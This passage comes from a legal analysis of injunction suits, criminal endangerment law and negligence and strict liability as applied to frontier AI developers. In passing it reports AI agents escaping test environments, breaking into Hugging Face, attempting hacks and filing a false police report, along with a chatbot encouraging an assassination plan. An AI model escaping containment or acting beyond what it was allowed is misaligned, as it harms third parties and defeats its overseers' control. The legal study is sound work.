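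The companies will probably argue that California has already chosen its policy. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks but lets them keep building, and the governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court said that judges may not use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid what the legislature has permitted, but that failing to ban something is not the same as permitting it. SB 53 also leaves nuisance law in force, so this defence should not end the case on its own. It may still make a judge reluctant to order a freeze.

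| Plaintiff | Main legal basis | Order sought on AI | Main evidence of danger | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California class action, 2023 | Misuse of private data | Freeze until OpenAI adopts safeguards | Expert survey and a remark by Altman | No freeze followed |
| Hawaii resident, 2025 | Product liability, negligence, nuisance | No ChatGPT in Hawaii until OpenAI adopts safeguards | OpenAI's own statements and dropped promises | No halt followed |
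| Florida, June 2026 | Consumer law, negligence, nuisance | No new models without outside approval | Security incidents and insiders' warnings | Motion pending |
| Eight states, October 2026 | Consumer law | No self-improving models unless aligned | Harm to ChatGPT users | No ruling on the merits |
| California, November 2026 | Unfair competition, nuisance | Safer development and testing | More than 80 reported losses of control | No ruling on the merits |
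| Four nonprofits, November 2026 | Unfair competition, including nuisance | No model beyond each company's current best | Security incidents and executives' warnings | No ruling on the merits |

### Standing, likelihood and causation

The attorneys general should have little trouble with standing, because they sue on behalf of the public. Standing is harder for the nonprofits, because since 2004 private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property as a result of the practice they challenge. Fear of extinction does not meet that requirement. But in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue because its staff had spent time countering an insurer's policy. The nonprofits could qualify in the same way if they diverted staff or money to deal with the companies' conduct,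 not counting the cost of the lawsuit.

California law also favours the state on temporary orders. Judges consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much harm each side would suffer before trial, and a stronger case on one factor can make up for a weaker case on the other. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a public authority is enforcing a law that provides for injunctions and will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. Bonta could invoke that presumption, but the nonprofits could not. To rebut it, the defendant must show that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm.

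In a press release carried by the Orlando Advocate, the nonprofits describe the risks as "imminent and catastrophic". Imminence is easier to prove for some harms, and catastrophe for others. More break-ins by AI agents are likely soon, but the known damage so far has been modest. An AI-assisted epidemic would be catastrophic, but an attacker must first choose to start one. Human extinction would be the worst harm, but the evidence for that risk is the weakest. Lawyers consulted for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue before a disaster happens.

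A judge should fit the order to the harm the plaintiff has proved. Evidence of repeated break-ins would justify better isolation and monitoring, and perhaps a pause in hacking tests. To justify a freeze on all more capable models, the nonprofits would have to prove a larger danger that better testing could not remove.

According to Athrappully, the plaintiffs cite a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. This gives them some help on causation, because it rules out the most obvious excuse for the breach of Hugging Face. But they must still show that a given developer's model caused or will cause the harm, and the law does not stop a developer from arguing that a human attacker was to blame.

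The plaintiffs' evidence also varies between defendants. The incidents at the start of the complaint filed by Platkin LLP all involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic. They include an attempt to hack a university's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and the bypassing of a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. The opening pages' case against Google, Meta and SpaceX consists mostly of quoted warnings. A judge could therefore find a continuing nuisance at one company and dismiss the claim against another.

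### How far an order could go

A ban on anything "more capable" than a company's current best model would be difficult to apply. A judge would have to decide whether it covered a model that was better at biology but worse at programming, or one that was better at detecting cyberattacks. The ban would also hold each company to its own best model, so a company that was behind could not develop a model as capable as one a competitor already sold. Florida's approach of requiring outside approval for each new model avoids some of these problems, but the judge would still have to say who approves a model and how safe it must be, which no Florida statute does.

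A court asked to freeze AI development would weigh the economic cost heavily. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. A judge could put lives ahead of the economic loss if deaths were likely, but if the danger is disputed, the certainty and scale of that loss give the companies a strong argument for a narrower order.

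Florida also faces a geographic problem, because the consumer law it cites provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state" and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. A Florida judge could more easily bar the sale of an unapproved model in Florida than stop OpenAI from training it elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. But a ban on sales would not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

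California's courts are better placed to order a halt, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in the state. A judge with authority over a company can order it to stop activities elsewhere, though the companies would argue that California's business law should not control a data centre in Texas. No state court could restrain a developer in China that had no connection with the state. The companies could therefore argue that a freeze would do more to change who builds dangerous models than to prevent them from being built.

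### What a warning from an executive proves

Plaintiffs can usually use a company's own statements against it in court, and AI developers have made many about the dangers of AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Researchers at Google DeepMind have written that artificial general intelligence could permanently destroy humanity.

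These statements are good evidence that the companies knew about the danger. Negligence depends partly on what a defendant could have foreseen, and a developer whose chief executive has warned of a biological attack can hardly argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. The statements are also useful where a company told its customers something more reassuring.

Executives' statements are much weaker evidence of how likely the harm is. Amodei's 25% covers the whole future of AI, including what other companies, governments and criminals might do with it, not just Anthropic's next model. Suppose a judge accepted his figure and spread it evenly over 50 future models from all the leading developers. Each model would account for half a percentage point, far below the likelihood of harm that *Winter* requires for a federal preliminary injunction. But if everyone alive could die, the expected loss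 would be about 40 million lives per model, which would easily satisfy a sliding-scale test. An executive's guess therefore doesn't settle which test courts should use, and it includes no measurements that a judge could check.

A company's reason for giving a warning affects how much weight the warning deserves. On 10 November, Anthropic warned in its share registration documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list dangers in such documents partly to protect themselves against later suits by investors. The warning also concerns the size of a loss, not its probability. Other warnings may be sincere, or they may be meant to impress investors with the technology's power or to encourage rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. A judge could find out more by questioning executives under oath about what they meant and what they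 had read.

Several complaints quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". The Hawaii plaintiff conceded that Altman was probably joking. Altman also made the remark months before he and others founded OpenAI, so he could not have been speaking for the company. Similarly, a warning from Elon Musk may be usable against his own companies but is not an admission by Google.

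Statements about a particular company's current work deserve more weight. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, said in September that he saw "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He also said OpenAI was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, according to Tom's Hardware. He has access to the company and little obvious reason to embarrass it, and he addressed both how soon the harm could come and how good the company's precautions are. But "meaningful" could mean 1% or 30%, and a court would need to know what he had seen.

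Former employees can help in the same way. Common Dreams reports that the nonprofits cite David Robinson, a former safety official at OpenAI, who compared the risks to something much larger than the meltdown of a single nuclear power station. His comparison describes how severe the harm could be, but a judge would find testimony about failed tests or ignored warnings more useful, if he could give it.

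Public warnings can also hurt a plaintiff's case. Florida and the eight states allege that OpenAI hid its products' risks. The company can reply that it did not hide a danger its chief executive described to the Security Council. The states' best answer is to rely on specific false assurances, as California does with OpenAI's claims about how it controlled its tests, because a customer cannot learn from a general warning about the end of the world that agents have been escaping from a test environment.

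### The companies' replies

OpenAI's most important reply is that it has already paused training of its most capable models. On 25 September, three days before Florida's motion, it said that all such training remained paused, along with testing and other work in which those models use tools. An agent had reached a public chatbot through a gap in its isolated environment. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said training would resume only when the company was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

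A pause weakens the case for an urgent order because a judge has less reason to forbid conduct that has stopped, but it usually doesn't end the case if the defendant is free to resume. Denver's airport won the deicing case because a dangerous return to its old practice was speculative. But OpenAI has said it intends to resume, and this was its second pause in less than three months. The dispute would therefore be about whether the new safeguards work. OpenAI wants to decide that itself, while Florida wants an outsider to decide until the case ends.

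OpenAI also objects that the states are singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. This is a weak defence to liability, because a speeding driver is not excused by other drivers speeding. It is a better argument about the remedy, because if a court stops one developer, customers and researchers may move to another that is less careful or less open about its failures. The company says that it has published detailed technical reports and independent investigations, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions. It would be a poor result if companies concluded from these suits that reporting nothing is legally safer than disclosing such problems.

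California alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted letters. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to do so. A judge can settle this dispute more easily than most questions about AI, by ordering the company to hand over the documents.

OpenAI also has a broader argument for continued development. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, have written that the future is safer if many people have access to powerful AI and society gets better at withstanding and recovering from disruption. They compare this to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving, the Los Angeles Times reported. The argument has some force against a freeze, because defenders also need capable models to find weaknesses before attackers do. It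 is less convincing for irreversible harm, because people made cars safer by learning from crashes that didn't threaten humanity as a whole. It also doesn't address California's complaint about testing, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been released to anyone.

Among the other defendants, Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit and the rest did not immediately respond. None of them had filed an answer by 13 November. But Amodei and Musk, like Altman, have voiced support for an industry-wide slowdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The companies could argue that an agreed slowdown or a national law would work better than an injunction from one court.

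Competitors who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law even if they do it for safety. AI users have brought a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that a federal judge had refused to let the SpaceX unit separate itself from the case. An injunction imposed on all the companies would reduce the antitrust risk, because each would be obeying a court order rather than an agreement with its rivals.

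## Criminal endangerment without injury

Plaintiffs suing AI developers ask civil courts for orders and money. Many countries also make it a crime to expose people to danger, so a prosecutor can sometimes seek a prison sentence before anyone is injured. Legislators wrote most of these offences with guns, cars and poisons in mind, so the offences fit a serious risk to one person nearby much better than a small risk to everyone.

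### Reckless endangerment in American law

American states once had a separate offence for each familiar danger. Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS 0707 0714* notes that these statutes all dealt with the reckless endangering of human life, so Hawaii adopted two general offences instead. Hawaii took the idea from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985). The institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, first adopted this template for state codes in 1962, and it influenced 34 of them over the next two decades.

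Section 211.2 makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* uses the same words. "May place" seems to cover someone who fires down a dark street without checking whether it is empty. But Pennsylvania's courts have required actual danger, so pointing an unloaded gun is not enough. New York's wording is narrower, requiring conduct that creates "a substantial risk of serious physical injury" (Public.Law, *N.Y. Penal Law Section 120.20*).

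Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave, which is worse than ordinary carelessness.

One court considered how large a "substantial" risk has to be in a case about a fatal skiing accident. In April 1997 Nathan Hall, a lift operator and former ski racer, skied straight down a bumpy slope at Vail, lost control and killed Allen Cobb. A detective knew of only two other fatal collisions on the mountain in eleven years. Two lower courts dismissed the manslaughter charge, and one reasoned that a risk of death was substantial only if death was more likely than not.

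In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court sent Hall to trial and held that a risk can be substantial even if its probability is well below 50%, because a court must consider both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Someone who puts one bullet in a revolver and fires at another person's head creates a substantial risk of death, although the chance is only one in six. Whether the risk is justifiable depends on its purpose. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 75% chance of killing the patient if the patient would certainly die without it.

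A jury later convicted Hall of criminally negligent homicide, and he received 90 days in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*. The decision helps interpret recklessness, but Hall had killed someone, and a one-in-six chance is far above most estimates of catastrophic risk.

### A one-in-a-million risk to 300 million people

Suppose a company's product gives each of 300 million people a one-in-a-million chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 300. If the risks are independent, the chance that everybody survives is about *e*⁻³⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. A prosecutor would say that the product is practically certain to kill another person. The company would reply that no identifiable person faces more than a trivial risk.

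The statutes' wording allows either reading. *Hall* helps the prosecutor, because the judges said the risk can be to "another generally" and need not involve a specific individual. But the company could cite the Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Griego* (2018). Police had twice caught Isidore Griego drunk at the wheel. The first time, he was swerving across the road, but the nearest oncoming car pulled over at least 100 feet away. The second time, he was asleep at an intersection with the car in drive and nobody else around. Prosecutors charged him with attempted reckless manslaughter of "any and all members of the public in his vicinity".

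The court threw out the convictions because Griego had not endangered an actual, "discernible person". Otherwise, it reasoned, prosecutors could turn speeding or distracted driving into a felony. Two justices dissented, arguing that only luck determined whether anyone came within range of Griego's car, and that this did not change the risk he had chosen to take. The case concerned attempted crimes, but a court could apply the majority's reasoning to reckless endangerment, whose definition also refers to "another person".

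A single catastrophe is harder to prosecute. If one event has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 300 million people, the expected number of deaths is still 300, but the chance that anyone dies is only one in a million. The prosecutor would have to rely entirely on the size of the harm. *Hall* allows a court to consider the size of the harm, but that case involved one death, and it doesn't settle whether 300 million possible deaths make a one-in-a-million risk substantial.

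Prosecutors have good reasons to avoid the question of whether expected deaths are enough for a conviction. Power stations, carmakers and drug companies all impose small risks on millions of people, and many of their managers would be criminals under that standard. Yet conduct can be criminal even when the risk to each person is small. If someone hid one poisoned bottle among a million on supermarket shelves, each buyer would face a one-in-a-million chance of death, and a jury would convict him. The power station differs because it supplies electricity, usually under a regulator's supervision.

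Jurors would therefore have to weigh an industry's benefits against its risks and find beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant's choice was a gross deviation. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* acknowledges that nobody can precisely define the risks a defendant may not ignore. The penalty for a conviction would also be light. In Pennsylvania, the maximum is two years in prison and a $5,000 fine.

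### Germany, France, Canada and England

German law distinguishes concrete from abstract endangerment. To prove a concrete endangerment offence, the prosecutor must show that the defendant put somebody in actual danger. Courts usually look for a near miss, in which only luck prevented the harm. An abstract endangerment offence punishes an act because it is typically dangerous, even if nobody was nearby. A drunk driver who almost hits a cyclist commits the concrete offence, while one who drives home along an empty road commits only the abstract one.

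An AI catastrophe may happen without a near miss first, so a concrete endangerment offence could come too late. An abstract offence would be more useful. For example, a parliament could make it a crime to test hacking agents on a computer connected to the internet, and prosecutors would not have to estimate the chance of disaster. But legislators would have to know in advance which acts are dangerous, and the law would sometimes punish people whose conduct was harmless.

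Article 223-1 of the French penal code punishes anyone who directly exposes others to an immediate risk of death, mutilation or permanent disability. The defendant must also have deliberately broken a specific safety duty in a law or regulation. The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a €15,000 fine, or a €75,000 fine for a company. A risk can count as immediate even if the illness would appear much later. In 2017 France's highest court upheld the conviction of a building company that had exposed people in Corsica to asbestos, although any cancers would take decades to appear.

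The requirement of a specific duty is the larger obstacle for AI. A general instruction to reduce systemic risks, like the one in the EU's AI Act, may be too broad to meet it. A rule requiring developers to isolate agents during hacking tests would be specific enough, but a breach would still have to expose people directly to a risk of death or serious injury.

Canada's offence of common nuisance applies to anyone who endangers the lives, safety or health of the public through an unlawful act or by failing to perform a legal duty. The defendant in *R. v. Thornton* had donated blood although he knew he had tested positive for HIV antibodies. Screening caught the donation, so nobody received it. The Ontario Court of Appeal reasoned in 1991 that even a slight risk endangers the public if the possible harm is catastrophic, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld his conviction in 1993.

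This comes closer than *Hall* to answering the one-in-a-million question. A Canadian prosecutor would not need to identify a victim and could argue that a small chance of a very large disaster is enough, but would have to find a legal duty that the developer had broken. Thornton had a duty to take care with blood because the criminal code covers medical procedures, but it has no comparable provision for training AI models.

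In England, a 2022 statute replaced the common-law crime of public nuisance with a statutory offence that carries a maximum sentence of ten years. A person commits the offence by intentionally or recklessly creating a risk of serious harm to the public or a section of it. Serious harm includes death, disease and damage to property. The statute does not say that the risk must be substantial. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and a developer would cite the benefits of its work as its excuse.

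English employers also have a duty to avoid exposing the public to health and safety risks, as far as is reasonably practicable. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London over poor maintenance of a cooling tower, where the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease could grow. The prosecutor did not have to prove that bacteria had escaped into the street, because a possibility of danger was enough. Once the prosecutor has proved the risk, the employer has to prove that it took every reasonably practicable precaution. An AI developer with staff in England has the same duty, but the link between an AI model and an epidemic is much less direct than the link between a cooling tower and a passer-by's infection.

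| Offence | Who must be in danger? | What risk is enough? | Main obstacle in an AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania: reckless endangerment | Another person | Conduct that may put someone in danger of death or serious injury | Courts want a real danger to somebody |
| New York: reckless endangerment | Another person | A substantial risk of serious injury | The probability may be too low |
| Germany: concrete endangerment | An actual person or thing | Usually a near miss | A catastrophe may come without one |
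| Germany: abstract endangerment | Nobody in particular | None beyond the forbidden act | Parliament must first define the act |
| France: article 223-1 | People directly exposed | An immediate risk of death or lasting disability | Breach of a specific safety duty |
| Canada: common nuisance | The public | Even a slight risk, if the harm is catastrophic | An unlawful act or breach of a legal duty |
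| England: public nuisance | The public or a section of it | A risk of serious harm | Recklessness and reasonable excuse |

### A frontier developer as defendant

If a developer releases a model after estimating that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping to start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the estimate would prove that the developer knew about the risk. A competitor that never made an estimate would be harder to convict, because the Colorado Supreme Court held that someone who is unaware of a risk is not reckless, even if he should have noticed it. Jurors can infer awareness from a defendant's expertise, and California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, but the rule still gives smaller developers a reason not to assess them.

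The developer would defend the release by pointing to new medicines and other social benefits. *Hall* limits this argument because it requires a court to examine what the defendant specifically did. Driving a truck with failing brakes is dangerous even though driving a truck is ordinarily safe. Similarly, the court would ask whether releasing this model with these filters was justifiable. If another month of work would have removed most of the danger, the benefits of AI in general would not excuse skipping that work.

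The surgeon's defence is also stronger than the developer's, because the patient gets the benefit and has usually agreed to the risk. The developer could more plausibly argue that its competitors release similar models with similar safeguards, which makes its conduct look less like a gross deviation.

To make the case look familiar, a prosecutor might compare the developer to an engineer who builds a bridge from substandard steel. The comparison is reasonable for a badly isolated test of hacking agents, since security engineers know how to isolate computers. It is weaker for loss of control, because engineers know how strong a bridge must be, but AI researchers have no accepted standard for showing that a highly capable system will stay under control.

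It may also be hard to prove that the company itself was at fault. Under the Model Penal Code, a company is generally guilty of a crime like this only if its board or a senior manager authorised the conduct or recklessly tolerated it. In OpenAI's case, the warning signs of May 2026 would count only if a prosecutor could find a senior person who understood them. American federal courts can hold a company responsible even for a crime that an ordinary employee commits in the course of his job. Germany does not convict companies of crimes, though its authorities can fine them.

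The breach of Hugging Face would be a poor case for reckless endangerment because the agents put data and servers at risk rather than lives. An attack on a hospital's computers would be much easier to prosecute because a prosecutor could identify particular patients who depended on them.

### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida's investigation of OpenAI concerns deaths that have already happened. Attorney General James Uthmeier announced it on 9 April 2026, citing self-harm by minors and the shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. He also said that AI should not lead to "an existential crisis or our ultimate demise", according to CBS News' *Florida launches investigation into ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, over alleged risks to minors*. OpenAI promised to cooperate.

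Later that month Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation (Engadget, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool with hundreds of millions of legitimate users. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) describes the criminal investigation as an expansion of the earlier one. Florida had announced no charges by late September.

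If Florida treated OpenAI as an accomplice to the shooting, it would have trouble proving intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses an English case in which a chatbot encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail to kill the Queen. When he told it that this was his purpose, it replied, "That's very wise." A human who gave that reply would probably have been guilty as an accessory, but a chatbot cannot legally have a guilty mind. Its maker would be an accessory only if it intended to help or encourage the crime. Krook's proposals for filling this gap include strict liability offences for developers, which would cover public harm and systemic risks and would not require proof of a guilty mind.

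Florida already has another offence that requires no injury, the misdemeanour of exposing someone to injury through culpable negligence, which means something close to recklessness. In principle, prosecutors could use it before a shooting, but they would still have to show that OpenAI consciously ignored a serious risk. They would also face the same dispute over whether a small risk to each of many people is enough.

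### The Senate proposal

Congress has not enacted a general offence of reckless endangerment, but some senators want to extend federal hacking law to AI agents. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that members of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI at a subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

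On the morning of 1 October, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, as "upcoming". Later that day, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it.

Existing hacking offences generally require a person to access a computer intentionally or knowingly, which makes them hard to apply to a company whose agents attack someone without instructions. According to MeriTalk's summary, the bill would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss through hacking. An agent has no mind that a court could find reckless, so the final text would have to specify whose recklessness counts.

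If a developer lacked reasonable safeguards, a prosecutor would only have to prove that it had "reason to know" its agent could hack. That is easier than proving conscious disregard, and it removes the advantage a developer could gain by not investigating what its agent can do. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing about its models' hacking ability when it was testing them for it. Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to face prison.

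The bill would punish risk alone only if missing safeguards were enough for an offence, even without an attack. That would be something like a German abstract endangerment offence. Hawley's account suggests a narrower aim. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he compares the idea to "if you break it, you pay for it" and takes no position on whether AI threatens humanity.

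### A crime of endangering humanity

In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the philosopher Catriona McKinnon proposes an international crime called postericide, which she defines as intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. The crime would not require anyone to have died. This is sensible because, after a near extinction, there might be few people left to hold a trial. The crime would protect present and future people together, so a prosecutor would not have to identify a particular victim.

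A serious objection is that people must be able to know in advance what criminal law forbids. Experts disagree so widely about the danger of AI that the same training run could count as an extremely grave crime or as ordinary business, depending on which experts the judges believed.

McKinnon could reply that recklessness protects people who honestly see no serious risk. But it would also make Dario Amodei, who puts the chance of a very bad outcome at about 25%, easier to convict than a competitor who built the same model and dismissed the danger. States could avoid this disparity by agreeing on a list of forbidden acts, such as continuing to train a model that has escaped from a containment test. Prosecutors would then only have to prove the act, but governments would first have to agree which acts are dangerous enough to ban.

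## Negligence and strict liability when harm is rare, delayed or hard to trace

Endangerment offences punish people for creating a risk. Tort law, which governs when someone must pay for injuring another person, normally requires an injury. The victim must prove who caused it and, in most cases, that the defendant was careless. A frontier developer could therefore expose millions of people to a small chance of death for years without owing any of them money.

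### Why courts pay for injury and not for risk

Suppose a leak from a chemical storage site gives each of a million people a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal cancer, and a court values each death at $10 million. About 100 people will die, a total loss of $1 billion. If the owner had to pay for the risk immediately, each of the million would get $1,000. Nearly all the money would go to people who never fall ill, and the families of those who die would get only $1,000 for each death. If the court waits until the deaths occur, it can compensate those families properly.

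Waiting for harm before making the owner pay works badly if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a single accident that kills all one million people. The expected loss is still $1 billion, but the accident will probably never happen, so the owner will probably never pay. If it does happen, he won't have enough money to cover the harm.

Some American courts make a partial exception for medical monitoring. In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), 339 residents had drunk well water polluted by a town landfill. The New Jersey Supreme Court let them recover about $8.2 million for regular medical tests, but nothing for their increased risk of cancer, which their experts had not quantified. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), experts thought that asbestos dust had raised a healthy railway worker's chance of a fatal disease by 1 to 5 percentage points. The US Supreme Court refused him a lump sum for future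 tests under the federal law on railway injuries.

The exception would help few people who fear harm from AI, since someone who fears a future epidemic, for example, has nothing to test for. If AI agents had entered a hospital's network, though, the hospital might claim the cost of searching for hidden access, because it would have to pay for that search now.

### Negligence by an AI developer

To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused a foreseeable kind of harm by doing so. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that American developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk. In one of their examples, a model writes a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes through a weakness in the company's containment and damages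 millions of machines. Two years after they published this, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

A developer's duty of care is less certain when a human attacker misuses the model. Courts usually ask whether the developer could have foreseen the misuse, and the industry's own warnings make that easier to prove. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable shootings, on the grounds that liability would be bad for society, and they expect states to differ over AI in the same way.

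To decide whether a developer had breached its duty of care, a court would look at statutes and industry practice. A developer that broke a safety law would have difficulty arguing that it had been careful. Following common practice would help its defence but wouldn't be a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer with weak filters couldn't escape liability merely by showing that its competitors' filters were just as weak.

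### The Hand formula

Hand later expressed reasonable care as a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner was careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, was less than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose an AI model has a 1 in 10,000 chance (*P*) each year of causing one million deaths. At $10 million per death, the loss (*L*) is $10 trillion and the expected loss (*P* × *L*) is $1 billion a year. The developer should therefore take any precaution that removes the whole risk for less than $1 billion a year.

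Most precautions remove only part of a risk, so a precaution's cost should be compared with the expected loss it prevents. If filters costing $100 million a year halve the risk and so prevent an expected loss of $500 million a year, the developer must install them. A second set that costs $300 million a year and halves the remaining risk prevents only $250 million, so the developer can leave it out. The developer would then run a 1 in 20,000 yearly risk of a million deaths without being negligent. That risk is 5,000 times the limit obtained by extending the British line for industrial accidents to a disaster of this size.

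The result also depends on a probability that nobody knows. For the attack described earlier, in which three steps must succeed, the estimates ranged from one in a million to one in a thousand a year. With a million deaths at stake, *P* × *L* would be between $10 million and $10 billion, so the first set of filters could be a waste of money or obviously necessary, depending on which estimate is right.

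Courts rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually ask jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the parties seldom have a reliable figure for *P*. Jurors may also resent a company that puts a price on lives. Critics still cite a 1973 analysis of fuel leaks in which Ford valued a death at $200,000.

In practice, the victim's lawyer usually names one precaution that the defendant left out and argues that it would have cost little and prevented the accident. This makes some AI cases easier, because the victim doesn't have to estimate the total risk from AI. For example, someone harmed by escaped AI agents could argue that OpenAI should have isolated its test computers properly.

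The formula also gives the developer a weaker incentive than it appears to. A company that skips the first set of filters saves $100 million every year and has a 99.99% chance of avoiding the disaster in any given year. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the company most eager to release a model may be the one that has most underestimated its danger.

### Harm that nobody can trace

Causation is often the hardest part of the claim. Suppose attackers would have a 1% chance each year of starting an epidemic without AI, and a new model raises it to 1.5%. If an epidemic then occurs, there is a one in three chance that it would not have happened without the model. A civil court normally requires more than 50%, so a victim with no other evidence would lose. Yet if such an epidemic would kill a million people, the model adds 5,000 expected deaths a year.

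A record of the attacker's conversations with the model could prove the link directly. The developer may have such a record if the model ran on its servers, but probably not if the attacker downloaded the model. A victim may never learn that AI was involved.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules when victims could not identify the company responsible. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman who developed a tumour years after her mother took the drug DES during pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay in proportion to its sales unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. DES pills were all made to the same formula, whereas AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, so a developer's market share is a poor guide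 to whether its model helped an attacker.

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, suggests borrowing from the Superfund law on hazardous waste, under which one polluter can be liable for the full cost if the harm can't be divided among those responsible. According to The Brighter Side's *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, he also wants companies to have to show, once foreseeable harm occurs, that they took adequate care. That would help a victim who knows which model was involved but cannot see how the developer tested it.

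### Liability without carelessness

Strict liability removes the need to prove a breach. Its best-known source is *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner's contractors built a reservoir above old mine shafts and the water burst into a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords made him pay because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped. English judges have since restricted the rule to extraordinary uses of land and no longer award damages for personal injury under it, so it would not help the victims of an AI-assisted epidemic.

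American courts turned the idea into a rule about abnormally dangerous activities. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, lists six factors for identifying such activities. Both sides in a case about frontier AI could use them.

| Factor | For strict liability | Against |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Agents have repeatedly escaped from tests | The known damage has been modest |
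| The harm is likely to be great | An epidemic could kill millions | Most failures are minor |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Nobody knows how to guarantee control of a highly capable model | Better isolation would probably have prevented the known breaches |
| The activity is not in common use | Only a few companies train frontier models | Hundreds of millions of people use them |
| The place is unsuitable | The harm can spread anywhere | A data centre is no more dangerous in a city than in a desert |
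| The danger outweighs the value to the community | No benefit could make up for a permanent catastrophe | AI may help to produce medicines and repair insecure software |

The *Restatement (Third)* reduces the list to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

India's Supreme Court went further in *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India* (1987), after oleum gas escaped from a chemical plant in Delhi. It declared that a business engaged in a hazardous activity has an absolute duty to compensate anyone the activity harms. In England, a defendant can sometimes escape liability under the *Rylands* rule by showing that a stranger caused the escape, but the Indian court allowed no such exceptions. It also said that larger and richer companies should pay more. If an Indian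 court classed frontier AI as hazardous, a developer could not avoid liability by showing that an attacker had misused its model.

### Whether frontier AI belongs on the list

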